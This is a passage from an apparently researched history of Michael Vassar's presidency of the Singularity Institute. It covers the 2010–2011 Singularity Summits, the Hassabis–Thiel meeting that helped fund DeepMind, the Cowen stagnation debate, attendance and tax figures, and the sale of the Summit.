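Researchers later found scaling laws, regular relationships between the computation used to train an AI system and how well it performs, which partly supplied the connection missing from Vassar's argument. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of a recent biography of Hassabis, even his laboratory underestimated these laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. The computing trend turned out to be more informative about AI than anyone could have shown in 2010. That counts in favour of Vassar's conclusion, though it doesn't make his original argument sound.

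More seriously, the premises are not independent. Good believed in an intelligence explosion because of the logical argument, so counting both his belief and the argument as evidence counts the same thing twice. Vinge's 1993 essay relied on progress in hardware, so his belief overlaps with the exponential data. The case therefore suffers from correlated errors, the same fault Vassar found in scholarship. If Good's reasoning is flawed, the logical premise fails, and so does much of the convergence.

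The premises still show that a reasonable person could take the Singularity seriously, which many academics doubted in 2010. They don't show that it was more likely than not, or when it would come. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk that July, Vinge (2010) called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future" and stood by his old range of 2005 to 2030. Like Vassar's odds from the year before, this wording leaves open how likely a catastrophe was.

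The news site Singularity Hub praised the talk, while the technology blogger Brian Wang rated it "average". James Randi, the stage magician and investigator of paranormal claims, spoke about consensus at the same Summit, and one of his investigations illustrates how people can agree on something false. Around 1980 he sent two young magicians to a university laboratory that studied psychic powers, and for a long time the researchers believed their tricks were real psychic feats. Several observers agreed, but they all assumed that their subjects were not cheating. People outside the laboratory who knew how conjurors work could see the problem. Vassar's scholar would have needed to count such people among the well-informed.

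### Killed by robots, or alive forever

At the opening reception, Vassar gave the Independent a much cruder account of the future. He said that people faced one of two futures: robots would kill them and everyone they loved, or they would "live forever". He added that some very clever people could make a strong case for each, so it was worth paying attention. The reporter thought he sounded sincere but slightly mischievous. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* then opened by quoting the line without his explanation.

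The remark has some merit as a summary of the Institute's concerns, since Salamon had described much the same two outcomes in 2009. If those are the main possibilities, even a small change in their odds is worth a great deal of effort.

Vassar's two outcomes leave out the possibility that no Singularity comes in time to matter to the listener. He had put the odds of one by 2060 at 70 per cent, which left a 30 per cent chance that it would not have arrived by the time a 50-year-old at the reception turned 100, and few people live that long. They also leave out people who survive without any power, like the jellyfish he had talked about the year before, and harm that people do to one another with AI that remains under their control. Making a strong case for each of two incompatible outcomes doesn't show how likely either is. Vassar told two vivid stories without probabilities, although the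 Institute, of which he was president, had built The Uncertain Future to discourage such stories.

Others at the Summit were more willing to admit that they didn't know when the Singularity would come. Goertzel told the Independent that he would be among the least shocked people if it came in 2015, and would not be amazed if it took until 2100. He thought that Kurzweil and others played down the "irreducible uncertainty" of creating things far more capable than people.

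Vassar presented the Institute differently to donors. On 7 December Vassar (2010) spoke at Breakthrough Philanthropy, a fundraising evening in San Francisco. The description published with the recording presents the Institute as an organisation that corrects the biases of "standard futurism and philanthropy", and lists the Summit, a visiting fellows programme and research on subjects from human rationality to the foundations of AI. It doesn't mention killer robots or promise immortality. This is close to the programme of "The Darwinian Method" and to the meta-level work Vassar had favoured since February 2009, and it is much easier to defend than the remark at the reception. But a donor who read only the description would learn that the Institute reasoned carefully about transformative technologies, not that it feared one of them might kill everyone.

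Some of the Institute's own sympathisers worried about the other groups presenting, which included promoters of life extension, nanotechnology and seasteading, the building of independent communities at sea. In the LessWrong thread *wonder who is going to be there*, a commenter pointed out that the Institute preached against scope insensitivity, the habit of giving small and enormous harms much the same weight. The commenter thought it did not look good to discuss life on converted oil rigs "in the same breath as the fate of humanity". Hanson had suspected in 2009 that the Summit gained credibility from its respectable speakers, but sharing a fundraiser with these groups could just as easily reduce the Institute's credibility.

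### Hassabis, Legg and Thiel's money

The most consequential event around the 2010 Summit was probably a conversation about chess. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman that year, both spoke in San Francisco. Hassabis argued for combining neuroscience with machine learning as a route to AGI. Legg, whom Vassar had named in 2009 as the kind of outside scholar the Institute should fund, spoke on universal measures of intelligence.

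DeepMind needed money, and Hassabis hoped to get it from Thiel. The fullest account comes from Hassabis's biographer, Mallaby (2026), whose *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis went to San Francisco for the Singularity conference after hearing that California had real venture capitalists. When he met Thiel there, he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, which Thiel had played seriously, and did not mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch and invested about $2 million, for half of the company by Mallaby's account.

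Hassabis has told a similar story. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the New York Times, as quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). In this version, the chess conversation happened at a party in Thiel's home, and the investment was about $2.25 million. The two accounts may well describe the same evening, since the Summit's opening reception was in an apartment borrowed from Thiel.

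The Summit gave Hassabis access to an investor he had already decided to approach. Mallaby said that there was "no plan B", since nobody else was willing to back an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away. But none of these accounts describes Vassar introducing the two men or recommending the investment. The New York Times' *Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement* (2023) names Yudkowsky as the host of the conference and Thiel as its funder, and omits Vassar. The Independent, reporting at the time, called Vassar the host. The evidence supports crediting him only with running the event where Hassabis and Thiel met.

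The meeting may not have served the Institute's purpose. Werking had complained in 2006 that the Institute was speeding up what it feared, and the complaint was stronger now that the Institute's own conference had helped finance a company that aimed to build AGI. Hassabis, like the Institute, hoped that careful people would build it first. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared the belief that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. That hope did not last: Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and the following year Elon Musk, who had also tried to buy it, joined Sam Altman in founding OpenAI as a rival.

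Hassabis was one of the calmer people at the 2010 Summit. He told the Independent that AI was so far from anything "dangerous or sentient" that researchers needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. In June 2026 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back in ten years and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Two months later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, as Google's leaders signalled that AGI was within reach.

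## New York 2011, the sale of the Summit and Vassar's departure

Vassar's last Summit as president took place in New York on 15 and 16 October 2011. Its theme was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the champion Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Jennings spoke, as did David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, and Yudkowsky gave a talk on open problems in Friendly AI. Vassar debated Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, for half an hour about whether innovation had slowed down.

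### The Great Stagnation

In *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book published in January 2011, Cowen argued that growth in American living standards had slowed since about 1973 because the country had used up its easiest gains. One of these was taking its cleverest children off the farm and educating them, which it could do only once. Cars, electric appliances and indoor plumbing had also transformed daily life. Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021) explains his view that once nearly everyone had them, further improvements were only marginal.

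Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* gives the figures Cowen used in another debate that year. Median income had not risen since 1997 and was only about 25 per cent higher than in 1973. There had been no net growth in jobs for a decade, and the rate of new ideas was about a sixth of what it had been in the 1920s and 1930s. A 25 per cent rise over 38 years is about 0.6 per cent a year, and at that rate income takes nearly 120 years to double.

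The economist Arnold Kling was sceptical when the book came out. He wrote on Econlib (2011) that he remembered the early 1970s as a great time to argue that resources were running out, and suspected that 2011 was a similarly good time to argue for stagnation. Cowen replied in the comments that Kling had overlooked the most important evidence, the income statistics. But median income depends on how an economy distributes its gains as well as on how much it innovates, and American output per person grew much faster than median income after 1973.

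By November, after watching Cowen debate the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Kling had more sympathy for Cowen. He suggested on Econlib (2011) that both men could be right. His reasoning depends on the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, which economists often use as a measure of technological progress. With typical weights,

residual = output growth − ⅓ × capital growth − ⅔ × labour growth.

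Suppose output grows by 2 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 0.5 per cent. The residual is about 0.7 per cent. If official figures miss improvements in the quality of equipment, and capital really grew by 4.5 per cent, the residual falls to about 0.2 per cent. The economy would then have better machines than the official figures show, which helps Brynjolfsson's case, and less unexplained progress, which helps Cowen's.

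Figures like Cowen's are hard to reconcile with the expectation of a Singularity, especially for Kurzweil, who expected exponential progress in information technology to transform other fields. In *Can You Live Forever?*, Zimmer described Kurzweil making that case at the 2009 Summit while swine flu was spreading through New York. Reading a virus's genome had become so cheap that scientists had published 4,087 complete flu genomes, but New Yorkers could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

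I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends mainly on how much each improvement helps with the next. If a country has five times as many researchers as before but gets new ideas at a sixth of the old rate, each researcher is producing a thirtieth as much, which suggests that ideas get harder to find. That is a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's *k* exceeds 1, but it isn't conclusive, because the additional researchers have ordinary human brains, whereas Good was considering machines better at research than the people who built them.

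Slow innovation would also allow more time to work out how to make AI safe. Thiel, the Institute's best-known donor, saw slow innovation mainly as a threat. In 2009, as Myers reported, he had explained the financial crisis as a failure of technology. He argued that every loan depends on future growth, so borrowers can't repay if growth falls short. Thiel spoke again in 2011. When Cowen announced the debate on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he recommended Thiel's writing on stagnation.

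Kling had written in January 2011 that "ten years from now, it may not seem that way at all". In April 2021 Cowen joined a panel of economists whose general view, Reason reported, was that the stagnation was coming to an end. They based this forecast on vaccines, batteries, driverless trucks and AI, but the expected growth had yet to arrive. Cowen warned that some advances, such as a malaria vaccine that mostly benefited poor countries, might never appear in American productivity figures. Another panelist, Catherine Tucker, said that businesses could need 20 to 30 years to learn how to use a technology as general as electricity. If she was right, weak productivity figures in 2011 were poor evidence of what computers would eventually do.

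Vassar's reply to Cowen is almost undocumented. MIRI lists the debate without a recording or transcript. Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) reports Cowen's view that American society had become too "egalitarian" and soft, and his admiration for nineteenth-century Germany, but does not mention Vassar. Vassar may have argued for rapid progress, as one might expect of the president of the Singularity Institute, but he could also have accepted everything Cowen said about the past and still expected machines to change the trend.

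### Teaching a machine to think

Vassar's views are clearer from his other appearances. On 4 June 2011 he spoke at a smaller Summit in Salt Lake City, which the Institute organised with Robert Brazell. Brazell opened by suggesting that reason had become scarcer than knowledge. Cannon (2011) reported in *Singularity Institute Summit in Salt Lake City* that Vassar took up the idea and urged the audience to understand thinking well enough to teach it to a machine.

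This is a demanding test of understanding, because a person can give a vague account of good reasoning and believe it is complete, but a program with a missing step doesn't work. The test also suits the method Vassar had described in San Francisco, because it checks a theory of thinking against a program that can fail.

The remark has done badly as a prediction about how AI would develop. Developers have since built far more capable systems by training them on huge amounts of data, without first working out how thinking works, and they still can't fully explain how those systems reach their answers. The remark holds up better as advice about safety, since it is hard to predict what a machine will do if nobody understands how it thinks. But good reasoning is only part of the problem. Cannon objected to a claim by another speaker, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, that intelligence was the solution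 to the problems behind dystopian futures. Cannon thought the intelligence would have to be benevolent, and the same applies to any machine that Vassar's audience might teach.

Vassar explained more of his reasoning on a panel with the AI researcher Doug Lenat and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. William Hertling's notes on the panel are undated but describe Vassar as president. Vassar said that Vernor Vinge had an amazing record of predicting technology by extending trends, and that this method stopped working at about 2030. He argued that since Vinge had been right before, there was a good chance that Vinge was right about the Singularity too. He called the years up to 2030 "the entire window of opportunity" for affecting history.

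The argument wrongly equates a limit on a forecasting method with an event in the world. Weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks, but nothing extraordinary happens to the weather then. Vinge's successes are a reason to trust his predictions over the sort of period in which people have been able to check them, but little evidence about a kind of event that has never happened.

Vassar's argument for an intelligence explosion was more original. He thought human progress had depended on how much deliberate, structured thinking people did. A few centuries ago they did very little of it, and it is still only a small part of all thought, yet it has achieved a great deal. Computers would probably think far more deliberately, so progress would accelerate sharply.

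If people spent 1 per cent of their thinking on deliberation (an invented figure), a machine that did nothing else would do 100 times as much per hour of thought. This large gain could happen only once, because the machine would already be deliberating all the time. For an explosion, Vassar's argument also required deliberation to keep producing better thinkers. Cowen's figures cast doubt on this, since deliberate research expanded greatly during the twentieth century while, by his measure, new ideas became rarer.

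On the same panel Vassar addressed Kip Werking's 2006 question about why the Institute did not work to delay AI. He agreed that slowing down would reduce the risk, but said that markets, governments and "collective human will" had never managed to slow down deliberately. This is too strong, since biologists in the 1970s paused some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and governments later phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those were narrow technologies with fairly clear dangers, and Vassar may have meant that nobody had slowed technological progress as a whole. His pessimism helps to explain why the Institute worked on making AI safe instead of campaigning to postpone it.

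### Did the Summit grow?

According to Cannon, the Salt Lake City event lost money because fewer people came than the organisers had expected. Cannon knew many local people who were interested in the subject but heard about the event only a few days beforehand. The main Summits did better, though how much better depends on the measure and the year used for comparison.

The table shows the attendance figures, the number of sessions on MIRI's list of recordings, and the programme income from the Institute's tax filings, as given in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2007 figure comes from a commenter on the 2008 announcement.

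| Summit | Days | Attendance | Sessions listed | Programme income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Stanford | 1 | more than 1,800 | 15 | none; free entry |
| 2007, San Francisco | 2 | about 600 | 25 | about $50,000 |
| 2008, San Jose | 1 | 500 places, sold out | 15 | unknown |
| 2009, New York | 2 | more than 800 | 31 | unknown |
| 2010, San Francisco | 2 | unknown; 1,100 seats | 21 | $158,891 |
| 2011, New York | 2 | unknown | 24 | $282,134 |
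| 2012, San Francisco | 2 | unknown | 17 | $295,086 |

The baseline attendance figure, for 2008, is in dispute. *Calling all transhumanists* put it at 1,000, which would mean that the audience shrank in Vassar's first year. But Klein had announced a limit of 500, so that figure is probably wrong unless it includes people who were not in the theatre. An increase from 500 to just over 800 is a rise of about 60 per cent.

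Even so, comparing with 2008 makes Vassar's record look better than comparing with earlier years would. The Summit had already run for two days in 2007, with 25 listed sessions, so his longer programme was partly a return to the earlier format. Neither of his New York Summits is known to have drawn as many people as the free event at Stanford. MIRI's statement that the Summit "regularly attracts over 800" people can't be true of 2007 or 2008, and no headcount confirms it for 2010 or 2011.

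The room in San Francisco had 1,100 seats, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), and tickets cost from $485 in advance to $685 at the door. The year's programme income would have covered only about 330 tickets at $485, so the number of seats doesn't show how many people paid. More than 330 people may have come, since students paid $100 less, people who referred others got further discounts, and speakers presumably paid nothing. The organisers also described a ticket as a tax-deductible donation, so the Institute may have recorded some of the money as contributions.

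The strongest evidence of growth is programme income, which rose by 78 per cent from 2010 to 2011, then by less than 5 per cent in 2012, after Vassar had left. *SIAI*, a donor's review of the tax filings, found that the Summit had been the only source of programme income up to then and that it made a surplus in 2010. According to a commenter on the review, the organisers had kept costs down that year by serving food at a nearby bakery instead of using the hotel's caterers. The 2011 figure may include fees from other events, such as the Salt Lake City Summit, so the Summit's own growth could have been smaller.

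Press coverage is harder to measure, but the move to New York seems to have helped. Zimmer first published his account of the 2009 Summit in *Playboy*. He arrived as a sceptic and still thought afterwards that human brains were far too mysterious for Kurzweil's timetable, but he no longer regarded the whole subject as half-baked science fiction, and three years later he spoke at the Summit. MIRI also mentions a front-page article in *Time* about the 2010 Summit.

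Amy Willey, the Institute's chief operating officer, organised the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who succeeded Vassar as head of the Institute, credited the Summit's success chiefly to Vassar and Willey. He did not mention Michael Anissimov, by then the Institute's media director, among the organisers.

### The budget and the letter of thanks

A year after he took over, Muehlhauser credited Vassar in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011, getting the Institute into many leading media outlets, and building relationships with academics, including Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. All three had spoken at Summits under Vassar.

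The tax filings partly support the claim that the budget doubled over two years. Spending rose by nearly half, from $644,669 in 2010 to $955,744 in 2011. Doubling would require spending of about $478,000 in 2009, which is plausible, but ProPublica has no extracted figures for that year. Revenue barely grew, from $914,898 in 2010 to $946,356 in 2011. Donations fell by about $92,000 in 2011 while programme income rose by about $123,000, so paid events kept total revenue from falling. In 2012, under Muehlhauser, donations rose by half, to just over $1 million. Vassar may have brought in some of those donors.

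The Institute also reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, Vassar's first year. In the discussion of the donor's review, a commenter familiar with the case said the Institute had pressed criminal charges, and that board members could now check its bank accounts online and reviewed transactions every month.

Muehlhauser thought Vassar's most important contribution might be building a community that met in person, rather than the Summit. Before that there had been mostly internet discussions. Vassar began building the community in New York in 2006 and 2007, before he was president, and Willey and Carl Shulman were among its early members who later joined the staff. After moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, he, Salamon and Shulman started the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought people to the Institute and produced more staff and supporters. This claim is more specific than the one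 about media coverage, and the names make it easier to believe.

But it was a letter of thanks, and Vassar still sat on the board of the organisation Muehlhauser ran. The same newsletter is less flattering about research, which Vassar had stressed in February 2009. Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, although journals had delayed some of them until 2013.

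### The sale and Panacea Research

Singularity University, an educational organisation founded by Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, approached the Institute in late 2011 about buying the Summit. The deal closed in December 2012. Muehlhauser compared it to a "successful exit", the profitable sale that company founders hope for, and credited Vassar with building something worth buying.

Neither organisation's announcement gave a price. ProPublica shows that the Institute received $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after receiving nothing in the previous two years. The filings don't identify the assets, but if most of the money came from the Summit, the price was up to about $700,000, or nearly three-quarters of what the Institute had spent in 2011.

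The agreement required the Institute to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer, and it became MIRI. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers. Muehlhauser described the previous 12 years as largely movement-building and said that the Institute would now concentrate on research. The sale of the conference that Vassar had put first among the Institute's successes in 2009 thus paid for the work he had said he wanted more of. The Institute expected to keep co-producing the Summit in some later years, but the October 2012 Summit was the last.

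Vassar had left the presidency by about January 2012 to join Panacea Research. He remained a director of MIRI, and the filing for 2014 still lists him as one. His interests had been moving towards medicine for some time. In early 2011, according to interview notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), he was planning a panel of well-known experts who would make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as diet. He hoped it would show that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. A commenter on the donor's review asked why such a panel would do better than ordinary survey papers, and another couldn't see what it had to do with the Institute's mission.

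Vassar later helped found MetaMed, a company that searched the medical literature on behalf of individual patients. The Institute's newsletters mention only Panacea Research, which may have been an earlier name for MetaMed or a separate business.
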